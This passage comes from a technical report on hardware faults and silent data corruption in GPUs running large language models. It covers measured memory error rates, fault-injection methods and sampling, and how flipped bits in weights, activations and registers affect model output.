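Zheng and colleagues also quote a much larger figure, 6,096 "implicit errors" in ByteDance's clusters over three months. At 514 FIT, it would take more than five million GPUs to produce that many incidents of silent corruption in that time, so most of these errors must have had other causes.

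### Errors that the memory hardware detects

It is easier to count the errors that hardware detects, because it records them in a log. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, compared two generations of NVIDIA GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. They followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 of the newer H100s for 146 days. They counted uncorrectable memory errors, meaning either two wrong bits in one word or repeated single-bit errors at the same location. (A lone single-bit error did not count, because ECC corrects it and Delta does not log it.)

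The A100s had 34 uncorrectable errors in 9.6 million GPU-hours and the H100s had 24 in 2.1 million, so the H100 rate was about 3.2 times as high. Most of the difference comes from memory capacity, which is 96 GB on these H100s and 40 GB on the A100s. Per gigabyte, the H100 rate was only about a third higher, which could easily be chance with so few errors. Cui and colleagues hypothesize that a lower signalling voltage and poorer heat dissipation may also have contributed.

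The two generations differed more clearly in the kind of error. On the H100s, 17 of the 24 errors involved two wrong bits in a word, compared with one of 34 on the A100s. However, the H100s had been in operation for less than five months. Delta's A100s had far more errors of all kinds during initial testing than in normal operation, so some of the H100 errors may be early-life failures. These H100s also share a module with a CPU, so standalone H100s may behave differently.

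An uncorrectable error can disrupt work even though the hardware reports it. In one case on Delta, a user's job failed 11 seconds after the error, and the machine accepted no new jobs for 19 hours. The GPU normally handles a bad row of memory by switching to a spare row at the next reset. In eight of the 24 cases on the H100s, this failed because no spare row was left. Both generations have at most 512 spare rows, although the H100 has more than twice the memory.

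Errors outside memory show the opposite trend. A small processor on the GPU that takes over some of the driver's work failed 3,857 times on the A100s and only three times on the H100s. The A100s also had 1,922 errors on the links between GPUs, and the H100s had none. Cui and colleagues think better driver software and closer hardware integration explain the improvement. Memory-management errors are the largest category, with 8,863 on the A100s. Programs can also cause these through invalid memory accesses, so the total number of logged errors is not a hardware failure rate.

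*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of machines, with 10,693 GPUs in three supercomputers observed over 67.77 million GPU-hours. One of the supercomputers is Delta, so the data partly overlap with those of Cui and colleagues. The table gives both studies' counts as rates, but the rows for Zhu and colleagues include only events with two wrong bits in a word.

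| GPUs | Events | GPU-hours | FIT | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, Delta (Cui and colleagues) | 34 | 9.6 million | 3,500 | 2,500–4,900 |
| H100, Delta (Cui and colleagues) | 24 | 2.1 million | 11,400 | 7,300–17,000 |
| A100 and A40, Delta (Zhu and colleagues) | 2 | 7.3 million | 270 | 33–990 |
| A100, Polaris (Zhu and colleagues) | 44 | 14.7 million | 3,000 | 2,200–4,000 |
| A100, Perlmutter (Zhu and colleagues) | 77 | 45.8 million | 1,700 | 1,300–2,100 |

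The rate of double-bit error events, each of which may include thousands of errors, is about 11 times as high on Polaris as on Delta. Since an event stops the program regardless of how many errors it includes, the rate of events is a better guide to lost work than the rate of individual errors. Zhu and colleagues conclude that error rates can differ between clusters by more than three orders of magnitude, but that conclusion depends on counting every double-bit error separately, and 39,144 of the 39,837 recorded on Polaris occurred on a single day.

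Errors also come in bursts, so the intervals in the table, which are based on a Poisson distribution, understate the real uncertainty. If events occurred at a constant rate, the standard deviation of the time between them would be about equal to the average, but on Perlmutter the average was 110 hours and the standard deviation 199 hours. Zhu and colleagues found only weak correlations with temperature, power and GPU utilization (at most 0.32), so these measurements would do little to help predict a burst.

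The rate of uncorrectable memory errors on Delta's A100s and H100s is roughly seven to 22 times the rate of silent incidents at ByteDance, though the machines, workloads and counting methods all differ. Detected errors mainly take up operators' time, but silent ones can leave a damaged model.

### Can memory corrupt data silently?

The two ByteDance studies disagree about memory faults. Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as the source of their incidents, but Lei and colleagues attribute one incident to the GPU's main memory. The training program had stored an FP32 number during the forward pass. When it read the number back in the backward pass, one bit had changed from 0 to 1, and ECC had reported no error.

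This is surprising because ECC should correct a single wrong bit. Lei and colleagues suspect that ECC failed. The bit may instead have changed on its way to or from memory. If it changed before the hardware computed the check bits, ECC would have protected the wrong value, and if it changed after the final check, ECC could not have detected the change. In either case, ECC would have worked as designed and the memory cell would have been sound. Several wrong check bits may also have led ECC to "correct" a data bit that was right, but the GPU would normally have recorded a correction.

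The NVIDIA paper *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* (2021) describes a different weakness of ECC. A GPU fetches the data for each memory access from a single memory device, and a code that could correct the failure of a whole device would be expensive and impractical. The paper also reports that errors affecting several bits are becoming relatively more common. This could explain why ECC sometimes misses a large error, but not why it missed a single flipped bit.

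The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The lack of correlation with ECC error counts in Zheng and colleagues' data is good evidence against ordinary memory errors, but not against errors that ECC doesn't detect, which would not appear in the counts. Lei and colleagues found a memory fault on only one of the eight machines they examined in detail. Memory is therefore probably an uncommon source of silent corruption on GPUs with ECC, but operators can't rule it out.

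### Recurring defects and one-off strikes

The other seven machines had faults in computation. Three failed in matrix multiplication, three in attention and one in normalization. Lei and colleagues saw no corruption from the links between GPUs, probably because error checks protect these links at several levels.

They traced one of the matrix faults to execution unit 94, one of the many small processors on the GPU. In an output of 768 by 2,048 numbers, the wrong values all came from this unit and formed a regular pattern, mostly in groups of four neighbours. The unit's matrix cores gave wrong results when multiplying bfloat16 numbers, but its vector cores computed the same inputs correctly. A defect at a fixed place in the circuit would explain this pattern, whereas cosmic rays would not keep hitting the same unit. The case also shows that defects are not limited to high-precision arithmetic,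 where Zheng and colleagues found them on four GPUs.

All 18 incidents were reproducible on the same GPUs, although the time until the next error ranged from seconds to days. The GPU that failed again a month after a reboot is consistent with this pattern.

None of the incidents was a one-off error, probably in part because ECC corrects most bits that a particle flips in memory, caches and registers, but not the wrong results of a defective arithmetic unit.

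The other reason is that a recurring fault is easier to catch by sampling. A test that checks 5% of operations has a 5% chance of detecting an error that occurs once, but if a defect corrupts 50 operations, the chance of detecting at least one is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Sampling can't explain the whole result, since most incidents came from comparing repeated computations, not from the sampled tests. Even so, 18 incidents are too few to rule out one-off errors. If 15% of the errors that AEGIS can detect were one-offs, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 18 independent incidents (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05).

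In fault-injection studies, researchers deliberately introduce errors to measure their effects. Tyagi and colleagues compare five studies of language models, including their own. Three of them inject transient faults, including a study of deployed models with more than 13 million runs. Flipping a single bit is a reasonable way to model one error and can show which bits and layers are most sensitive, but it is a poor model of a defective GPU, which can make errors in the same operation for weeks, corrupt neighbouring values together and fail only for certain inputs. During training, each error may alter the weights before the next one occurs. To estimate the risk to a real cluster, researchers also need to inject recurring faults, with rates and patterns taken from defective hardware.

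## How are the effects of a fault measured?

Researchers measure the effects of a fault with fault injection. They run a program normally, run it again with a deliberate error, and compare the two results. Waiting for enough natural errors to study would take too long, because at the rate measured at ByteDance, an average GPU would have one incident in about 220 years.

### An injection experiment

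In *The Art of Fault Injection*, Benso and Di Carlo (2011) describe a fault injection experiment by the faults to inject, the inputs to run, the data to record and the measure to compute from that data. Each fault has a fault model (such as a bit flip or a stuck-at fault), a location and a time. For example, researchers testing a language model might save its answer to a prompt, then repeat the prompt with the same random choices but flip bit 14 of one activation in layer 12 while the model processes the fifth token. If the answer is unchanged, the model has masked the error.

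The number of possible experiments is the number of fault models times the number of locations times the number of moments, which is usually far too many to try. Testing combinations of locations takes even more experiments. For example, an exhaustive search for the five most fragile layers of a 153-layer network would have to test 654 million combinations, which at 20 seconds per test would take more than 400 years (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022, *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*).

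Results also depend on what counts as a failure. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, call a fault critical if an image classifier's top answer is wrong. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, count any change from the clean run's top answer as a failure, even if the fault replaces one wrong answer with another. For training, Tyagi and colleagues compare the finished models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They ignore differences below 1% because repeated runs without faults differ by that much, so they would miss smaller effects of a fault.

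Experiments with similar aims can give very different results. Huang and colleagues compare two studies of image classifiers. In one, accuracy dropped sharply when one bit in ten million was wrong. In the other, it began to fall only when more than one bit in a hundred thousand was wrong. Huang and colleagues consider both results correct and attribute the difference mainly to the number formats the networks used.

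### From particle beams to training code

Researchers can introduce the error at several levels, from the physical chip to the numbers in a program:

| Level | What researchers disturb | Realism | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle beam | A working chip | Real strikes on real circuits | Chip runs at full speed, but tests need a beam facility |
| Chip-logic simulation | A detailed model of the circuits | Any modelled circuit can fail, and its protection responds | Very slow |
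| GPU instructions | Registers on a working GPU | Real hardware computes with the wrong value, but many circuits are out of reach | Practical for training runs |
| Tensors | Numbers in the training or inference code | Researchers must assume what the error looks like | Practical for very large numbers of tests |

In a particle beam, a chip receives as many strikes in hours as it normally would in years. Few laboratories have such a beam, and researchers can't aim it at a particular bit, but beam tests are useful for checking other methods. In *Statistical Fault Injection* (2008), Ramachandran, Kudva and colleagues flipped bits in a hardware emulation of IBM's POWER6 processor and validated the method against beam tests of the chip. However, beams mainly reproduce transient faults, whereas all the incidents that AEGIS detected at ByteDance came from recurring faults.

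Engineers can reproduce a permanent defect by simulating the chip's logic. They use either a register-transfer level (RTL) model, which describes the chip's registers and the logic between them, or a more detailed model of individual logic gates. They can hold any point in the model at 0 or 1 and follow the error through the circuits. This takes so much computing time that training even a small language model this way is infeasible. Tung and colleagues used more than three million simulator hours, or over 340 years on a single simulator, for a set of small test programs.

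*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* uses the third level. Its experiments rely on NVBit, a tool that inserts code before and after individual GPU instructions. Just before a matrix-multiplication instruction runs, the inserted code flips selected bits in one of the instruction's input registers. The tensor core multiplies the wrong number, and the code then restores the register so that later instructions read the correct value. This corrupts only the computation, as a defect in an arithmetic unit would. But the method can't place a fault inside the tensor core, and the experiments cover only matrix multiplication. They also inject errors more often than large clusters have reported, so they are stress tests and don't estimate how often training would fail.

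At the tensor level, researchers change numbers directly in a framework such as PyTorch. They don't need a chip design and can test a network before the chip that will run it exists. It is hard to decide which numbers to change and how.

### Why one flipped bit is often a poor model

Most studies at the tensor level flip a single random bit. Benso and Di Carlo give a good reason for this, that particle strikes do flip single bits in memory, and a bad one, that a single flip is the easiest fault to inject. Researchers pause the program, change the bit and let the program continue. To imitate a permanent fault, they must restore the wrong value each time the program overwrites it.

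A fault in an arithmetic circuit often changes several bits of the result. Suppose a circuit should multiply 3 by 5, which is 11 by 101 in binary. If the last bit of the 3 is wrong, the circuit multiplies 2 by 5 and returns 1010 instead of 1111, so two output bits are wrong. In Tung and colleagues' simulations, single-bit changes were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Other faults turned the result into zero, infinity or NaN.

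One fault can also corrupt several numbers at once. He, Balaprakash and Li (2020), in *FIdelity*, studied NVDLA, an open-source NVIDIA chip design for running neural networks. To save energy, NVDLA loads a number once and uses it in many multiplications. In the configuration they tested, each input goes to 16 multipliers at the same time, so a bit flipped on the way can corrupt 16 neighbouring outputs. By their count, about 56% of the chip's flip-flops (circuits that each hold one bit between clock cycles) can affect more than one output. An experiment that corrupts only one random activation would represent these faults poorly.

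Because NVDLA moves data in a regular order, He and colleagues could work out in advance which outputs each fault would affect and write software rules to imitate the fault. They checked the rules against 60,000 RTL simulations, of which about 10,000 produced an error or caused a timeout. In all 8,262 cases where the fault was in the circuits that carry data, the software changed the same outputs to the same wrong values.

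The rules were less exact for control circuits. In the 138 cases involving local control, the software identified which output would be corrupted but could only give it a random wrong value. The rules treat every fault in the circuits that control a whole layer as a system failure, although about 9.5% of those faults had no effect in simulation. Even so, the rules were accurate enough for He and colleagues to run 46 million experiments in software. The approach covers only transient faults, and it suits simple, regular chips better than GPUs, which have more complicated scheduling.

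### How LLM-PRISM carries chip errors into training

Tyagi and colleagues' method, LLM-PRISM, addresses permanent and intermittent faults on a GPU. They first simulate defects in small parts of the chip and record the errors, then reproduce those errors in the software that trains a model:

1. They record the computations of a real training job and replay them in an RTL simulation of the units that such a job uses most, including tensor cores, registers and caches. The simulation uses the design of the H100, the same type of GPU that later runs the training experiments.
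2. They inject stuck-at faults into each unit in proportion to its area on the chip, since a larger unit has more places for a defect.
3. For each fault, they record an error signature, which consists of the bits that changed, the size of the numerical error and the pattern of wrong values.
4. They discard faults that the chip masks, corrects or reports, because these cause no silent corruption.
5. They reproduce the remaining errors in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large language models.

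Researchers collected more than 6,000 signatures. A fault in one tensor core corrupted three-by-three patches of the output matrix, always in the same bit position. A fault in another arithmetic unit left most results correct but occasionally produced a very large error. A third fault, in a cache, corrupted a whole row of a matrix.

These patterns differ from random flips in ways that could matter for training. Neighbouring values are corrupted together, often in the same direction. A bit stuck at 1 can only change a 0 into a 1, which in the exponent or mantissa makes a finite number larger in magnitude or turns it into infinity or NaN. Random flips can also make it smaller. In real hardware, one of ByteDance's defective GPUs showed a similar pattern, with wrong values in groups of four.

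LLM-PRISM uses seven settings to turn a signature into a training experiment. Three stay fixed for the whole run because they describe the defect. The other four depend on the work the faulty unit is doing, so the program draws them again for each error.

| Setting | Meaning | During a run |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Which GPU is faulty | Fixed |
| Fault checkpoint | The training step at which errors begin | Fixed |
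| Error rate | The chance of an error at each later step | Fixed |
| Layer | Which layer of the model the error affects | Redrawn |
| Training phase | Whether it affects activations, gradients passed backwards or weight gradients | Redrawn |
| Fault density | How much of a small block of the tensor is wrong | Redrawn |
| Bit-flip profile | Which bits change | Redrawn |

An error rate of 1 represents a permanent fault that causes an error at every step. At a rate of 0.01, a run with 10,000 steps left would have about 100 errors. This makes thousands of complete training runs practical, at least for small models. Tyagi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters.

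The signatures are a clear improvement on random flips, but the method still simplifies real defects. It randomizes whether an error occurs at each step, whereas the defective GPUs at ByteDance failed more often on some inputs than on others. A real fault might cause no errors for most of a run and then cause them repeatedly when the numbers reach a certain range. Tyagi and colleagues also give single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit patterns, although Tung and colleagues found that single-bit flips are a minority.

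### How many faults to inject

Since nobody can test every possible fault, researchers inject a random sample. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection: Quantified Error and Confidence*, proposed a way to calculate how large the sample must be. Ruospo and colleagues give the formula as

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p))).

Here n is the number of faults to inject, N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, and p is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. The value of t depends on the desired confidence (1.96 for 95%, 2.58 for 99%). Researchers who don't know p set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

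Consider a model with 7 billion weights in bfloat16. It has 7 × 10⁹ × 16 = 1.12 × 10¹¹ weight bits, so N is 1.12 × 10¹¹ if each fault flips one of them. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, e is 0.01 and t is 1.96. When N is this large, the formula reduces to

n ≈ t² × p × (1 − p) / e² = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604.

The size of the model hardly matters. A network with only a million weight bits would still need 9,513 flips.

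The result is an average over all weight bits and over the prompts in the test. It says little about rare but critical bits. Suppose one bit in a million would ruin the model's output if it flipped. The model would have 112,000 such bits, but the chance that 9,604 random flips miss them all is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)⁹⁶⁰⁴ ≈ 0.99.

A test with no failures is therefore weak evidence that critical bits don't exist. At 95% confidence, it shows only that fewer than about 0.03% of the bits are critical, which could still be 35 million bits. Researchers would need about three million flips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 112,000 critical bits.

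For a single random fault, missing these bits makes little difference, since the fault would hit one of them only one time in a million. Missing them matters more to an engineer who wants to know which parts of the model to protect.

### Sampling by layer, bit and value

A sample from the whole network is also too small to compare the network's parts. Ruospo and colleagues calculated that ResNet-20, a small image classifier, needs 16,625 fault injections for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence. Only 27 of these would fall in the first layer, where the margin could be as wide as 25 points. They therefore treat each bit position in each layer as a separate group and apply the sample-size formula to each group.

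This takes many more injections, 4.9 million for ResNet-20. To reduce the number, Ruospo and colleagues estimated p for each bit position from how much a flip would change the weights. Flipping the lowest mantissa bits barely changes a weight, so those bits get a small p and need few injections. This cut the total to 207,837, or 1.2% of all possible faults. They also injected all 17 million faults, which took about 37 days, and the sampled results agreed closely with the full results.

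The same idea can help with the 7-billion-weight model. Suppose it has 32 layers of equal size and all 112,000 critical bits are in the highest exponent position. Testing 9,604 flips of that bit in each layer, or about 307,000 in total, gives a better than 99% chance of finding at least one critical bit. The same number of flips spread over all the weight bits would give only about a 26% chance. The gain depends on guessing the right bit position, so researchers should still run some tests on the other positions.

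The effect of a flip also depends on the number it changes. In bfloat16, flipping the highest exponent bit changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸ but 3.140625 to almost zero. Bires and colleagues' method, TreeFI, therefore divides the values in each layer into ranges within which flipping a given bit has a similar numerical effect. It runs more tests in ranges that contain many values or whose outcomes are hard to predict, then weights each range's failure rate by how often its values occur. If 95% of values lie in a range where no flip changes the answer, and 5% lie in a range where 40% of flips change it, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%.

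On a small image classifier, TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while an earlier method that samples by layer and bit needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. TreeFI's estimates stayed within one percentage point of an exhaustive test. However, Bires and colleagues tried 88 combinations of settings, and 28 of them were off by more than one percentage point for at least one layer and bit. Nobody can run an exhaustive test on a large language model to check the settings.

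Better sampling also can't correct a list of faults that leaves out the important ones. All the flips in the 7-billion-weight example are in stored weights, which ECC normally protects, whereas most of the faults that Lei and colleagues traced at ByteDance were in computation. Benso and Di Carlo also warn that uniform sampling treats every location equally, even if the program uses one constantly and another only once. To estimate the risk in service, researchers need to weight their results by how often each kind of fault occurs and how often the affected part is in use.

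### Random faults and deliberate ones

An attacker could do more damage than failure rates from random faults suggest, because an attacker would choose the most harmful bits. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) cites an attack that made an image classifier malfunction by changing 13 of its 93 million weight bits. A random test would almost certainly miss that combination, so a network that tolerates random faults may still be easy to sabotage.

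## What does a corrupted value do to a deployed model's output?

A deployed model's weights no longer change, so a hardware error can affect users only through the numbers the model computes for their requests. Most single errors don't change the answer. Whether one does depends largely on its size, and one flipped bit can produce an error of almost any size.

### Flipping the bits of 0.5

In bfloat16, the number 0.5 has a sign bit of 0, an exponent field of 126 (01111110 in binary) and a mantissa field of 0. Flipping a single bit has these effects:

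| Flipped bit | Position | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 | 0.50390625 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 6 | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 7 | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 13 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 14 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Sign bit | 15 | −0.5 |

The exponent bits are numbered here from j = 0 on the right to j = 7 on the left. According to *TrainSDC*, flipping bit j multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the highest bit, the factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

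Flipping the highest exponent bit can therefore make a value much smaller or much larger. The exponent field of 3.0 is 128 (10000000), so the flip changes the field to 0 and the value to about 6 × 10⁻³⁹. The exponent field of 1.0 is 127 (01111111), so the flip changes the field to 255 and the value to infinity. 1.5 has the same exponent field but a nonzero fraction, so it becomes NaN. Most weights are well below 1 in magnitude, so flipping their highest exponent bit gives a huge number.

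FP16 limits the damage because its exponent has only five bits. Flipping the highest one multiplies 0.5 by 2¹⁶, which gives 32,768.

Quantized models store their weights as small integers to save memory. In a typical 8-bit format, each weight is an integer from −128 to 127 times a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 0.004, the program stores 0.5 as 125 (01111101). Flipping the highest bit gives −3 (11111101), so the weight becomes −0.012. A single flip changes the integer by at most 128, so it changes this weight by at most 128 × 0.004 = 0.512.

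### From a wrong value to the next token

Suppose an arithmetic unit returns one wrong activation while the model processes a token. The next matrix product multiplies this activation by many weights and adds each result to a different sum. If 0.5 has become 1.0 and one of the weights is 0.02, that weight's sum changes by 0.01, which rounding may remove. If 0.5 has become 1.7 × 10³⁸, the same sum is wrong by about 3.4 × 10³⁶, and nearly every other sum for this token is also far off.

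In the feed-forward network, the nonlinear function can mask an error. Many current models use SiLU, which multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It turns −8 into about −0.003 and −5 into about −0.03, so an error that changes one of these inputs into the other nearly disappears.

In attention, the softmax limits the effect of errors in queries and keys. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an error changes the last score to −1,000, the shares become 0.73, 0.27 and 0, which may hardly matter. If it changes the score to +1,000, the model attends only to the last token, and attention returns a value vector that is uncorrupted but wrong for the context. In *TrainSDC*'s measurements on two small models, the softmax and the residual addition strongly weakened such errors, although in training they did the most lasting damage. The softmax does not limit errors in value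 vectors in this way, because a corrupted value of 1.7 × 10³⁸ with a share of 0.09 still adds about 1.5 × 10³⁷ to the output.

Normalization limits the size of a large error but does not restore the information lost to it. It divides a vector by a measure of its overall size, commonly the root mean square. The vector (1, −1, 1, −1) has a root mean square of 1. If the first entry becomes 1.5, the normalized vector is about (1.31, −0.87, 0.87, −0.87), which is still similar to the original. If the first entry becomes 1,000, the root mean square rises to about 500 and the normalized vector is about (2, −0.002, 0.002, −0.002), which leaves the correct entries close to zero.

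It also works on a copy of the residual stream, so the wrong number stays in the running sum. A small error may matter less as later layers add their own terms, but if the error is large, rounding can erase those terms.

An error can still be masked at the last step, when the program chooses the next token. If "Canberra" has a score of 14.2 and "Sydney" 12.9, a program that always picks the highest score will still answer "Canberra" unless the error reverses this 1.3-point gap. If the program instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, a smaller error can also change the answer, but only occasionally.

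### How an error reaches later tokens

Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the answer. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) shows a maths solution in which a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step, and the model continued from that error to a wrong result.

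An error can also affect later tokens even when the current token is correct. A corrupted residual stream produces wrong keys and values in the layers that follow, and these are stored in the cache, where later tokens may attend to them. Huang, Di and Li (2026) write in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that generation continues normally if a computation fault does not alter the current token, but they also note that corrupted activations enter the cache.

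The researchers also flipped bits directly in the cache during a multiple-choice science test. Accuracy fell by only 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points, depending on the model, but the layer made a large difference, and they don't know why. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy was 82.5% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.3% with faults in layer 9's.

The moment of the fault matters too. Huang, Di and Li tested three models with about 4 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks, with one flipped bit per answer. The table shows average accuracy for three of the tasks when the flip was in an activation:

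| Task | No fault | Fault while reading the prompt | Fault at the first token | Fault at a later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 83.7% | 82.8% | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 61.2% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |

For yes/no questions, the first token is the answer, so later faults can't change it. For programming tasks, the last column probably understates the risk, because some of the randomly timed faults occurred after the model had finished its answer.

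Some later tokens matter far more than others. Huang, Di and Li took one maths problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most positions but fell by up to 10 percentage points at two. They suggest that the critical tokens are often numbers used in the calculation, and that an error in a word like "the" does little harm.

The method of choosing tokens can also help. Beam search builds several candidate answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, so it can drop a candidate that contains an unlikely wrong token. Sun and colleagues found that beam search made two fine-tuned models more resilient to computation faults, and that two candidates gave most of the benefit.

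### Wrong activations and wrong weights

A wrong activation is gone once the program has used it, apart from its traces in the cache, but a wrong weight stays in GPU memory and is used in every request until someone reloads the model. If the wrong weight spoils an additional 2% of answers on a server that handles 100,000 requests a day, users receive 2,000 more bad answers a day.

Wrong weights and wrong activations also spread differently. The input to a matrix product has one row of numbers per token. A wrong activation is one number in one row, and the next product spreads the error across that row. Other tokens remain correct until attention reads from the damaged one. A wrong weight is used to compute every row, so it corrupts one number for every token, and the next product spreads the error across all the rows. Sun and colleagues observed both patterns after flipping the highest bit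 of a weight and of an activation in the same layer. Servers often process several requests together, and a wrong weight then affects all of them.

A defective arithmetic unit corrupts activations repeatedly, and reloading the model does not help. Most inference experiments inject a single fault per answer, so their failure rates don't directly apply to a defective GPU.

### The largest inference campaign

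Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults, using about 4,800 GPU-hours. They mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B, along with versions fine-tuned for translation and summarization. The nine datasets covered multiple-choice questions, maths, translation, summarization and question answering. In each run, they flipped one or two bits of an activation, or two bits of a weight, at a random place in the model's large matrix layers.

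They report the loss of performance relative to the same model without faults:

| Tests | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Average over all tests | 2.28% |
| Multiple-choice tasks | 1.65% |
| Tasks that require generated text | 3.2% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.85% |
| Worst case: Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K, faults in weights | 13.09% |

These losses apply only to answers generated while a fault occurs, so they do not mean that 2.28% of a healthy service's answers are wrong. The change in accuracy also understates how many answers change, because a fault occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. On one test of truthfulness, accuracy rose under some faults.

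Multiple-choice tasks are more robust partly because the program only compares the scores of a few options, whereas an error in a generated answer can affect many more tokens. Sun and colleagues divided the wrong maths answers into distorted ones, with repeated or meaningless tokens, and subtly wrong ones, which read normally. Most were subtly wrong, except when Qwen2.5 had a corrupted weight. Faults in weights distorted 13.28% of outputs, compared with 0.89 to 1.21% for faults in activations. Bit flips in the mantissa never caused distorted text, and flips in the highest exponent bit were the most harmful for both kinds of failure.

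A user would probably notice meaningless text, but a plausible wrong number is much harder to spot. Huang, Di and Li also saw a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese after some faults, much like the effects of the software bugs at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Sun and colleagues conclude that designers could gain more by protecting memory than by reducing computation errors. The evidence for this is weaker than their failure rates suggest, because they chose two-bit faults in weights, which ECC cannot correct but would normally detect, stopping the program. Their memory results matter more for computers without ECC. Chen, Tan and colleagues, in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, note that old or resource-constrained hardware often lacks error correction. Sun and colleagues' results also apply to weights that were already wrong when the memory computed the check bits.

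*ReaLM* (2025) instead assumes that ECC handles memory faults and injects only transient errors in computation, which is closer to the situation in data centres. It also leaves out permanent faults on the grounds that they are relatively easy to detect, but ByteDance found otherwise.

### Crashes are more common than wrong answers

Experiments that change only weights and activations can't show what happens when a fault corrupts a memory address. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the registers that individual GPU instructions read. They tested six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters on an A100.

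One flip caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If every flip acts independently, eight flips should cause trouble in

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 86%

of runs. The steep rise is therefore about what one would expect from eight separate chances of failure.

A single bit flip caused a crash far more often than a silent corruption. In another series of 3,000 single flips per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent corruptions, or about 1% of runs, even though they counted any changed token as a corruption. They traced 89% of the corruptions to wrong numbers and 11% to wrong addresses. In one case, a flip changed a number from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. In another, the GPU computed the right number but wrote it to the wrong place in memory.

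The position of the bit mattered much more for silent corruption than for crashes. Flipping bit 30, the highest exponent bit in FP32, silently changed the output in about 23 to 24% of runs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. Flipping the lowest bits did so in fewer than 1% of runs but still caused crashes in about 17%. Many registers hold integers used to calculate addresses, and even a small change can make an address invalid.

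A random bit flip in a register is more likely to make a user's request fail than to produce a wrong answer. This may not hold for a defect in a matrix unit, because it corrupts numbers rather than addresses.

### Which parts of the model mask errors

Chai and colleagues also measured how often a wrong result from one component changed the model's output. The share was generally below 2% for normalization and about 3 to 6% for attention and the feed-forward network. It was highest for the final matrix, which scores the vocabulary, where it exceeded 18% in the smallest Qwen3 model. This fits the fact that no later layer can weaken an error in the final scores.

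The last layers are fragile for a similar reason. When Huang, Di and Li injected errors into Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy on the science test was 81.3 to 82.2% for faults in the first 29 layers and 80.2 to 80.4% for faults in the last three. The most sensitive part of the last layer was the second feed-forward matrix, which reduces a long vector to the size of the residual stream. Huang, Di and Li think this reduction concentrates errors, whereas the first matrix spreads them over more numbers. The second matrix's position may also matter, because its output enters the residual stream without passing through the nonlinear function.

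Studies disagree about how sensitive the first layers are to errors. Chai and colleagues found that errors in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B changed the output in nearly 30% of cases, far more often than errors in its middle layers. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* indirectly supports this finding. Its experiments deleted whole layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Changes to the early and final layers did the most harm. Deleting a layer is very different from a hardware fault, but both results suggest that the middle layers tolerate errors best.

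Larger models are not clearly safer. Sun and colleagues found no consistent trend among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Chai and colleagues found that the larger model of each family had fewer failures overall, but some of those failures were crashes.

### Are quantized models resilient?

Before 2025, much of the evidence came from image classifiers. A 2019 study found that for nearly half of a classifier's weights, flipping the highest exponent bit could severely damage the classifier. Integer weights have no exponent, so researchers began to recommend quantization as a defence.

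Newer experiments on language models support this for the weights themselves. Sun and colleagues flipped two bits at a time in 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5 7B, and both versions kept nearly 100% of their normal accuracy. Among the other formats, they found FP16 the most resilient, followed by FP32 and then bfloat16, and Huang, Di and Li found the same order.

But a quantized model contains more than integer weights. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) tested a small 8-bit network that recognized handwritten digits on an AMD accelerator. They flipped each of the roughly 47,000 bits in the model file, one at a time, and ran each altered model on the device. Serious trouble followed from flipping only 0.33% of the bits in the weights and biases (constants that a layer adds to its results), but about 21% of the bits in the whole file. Some of these flips crashed the application,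 others froze the entire device, and 4.5% of all flips severely reduced accuracy.

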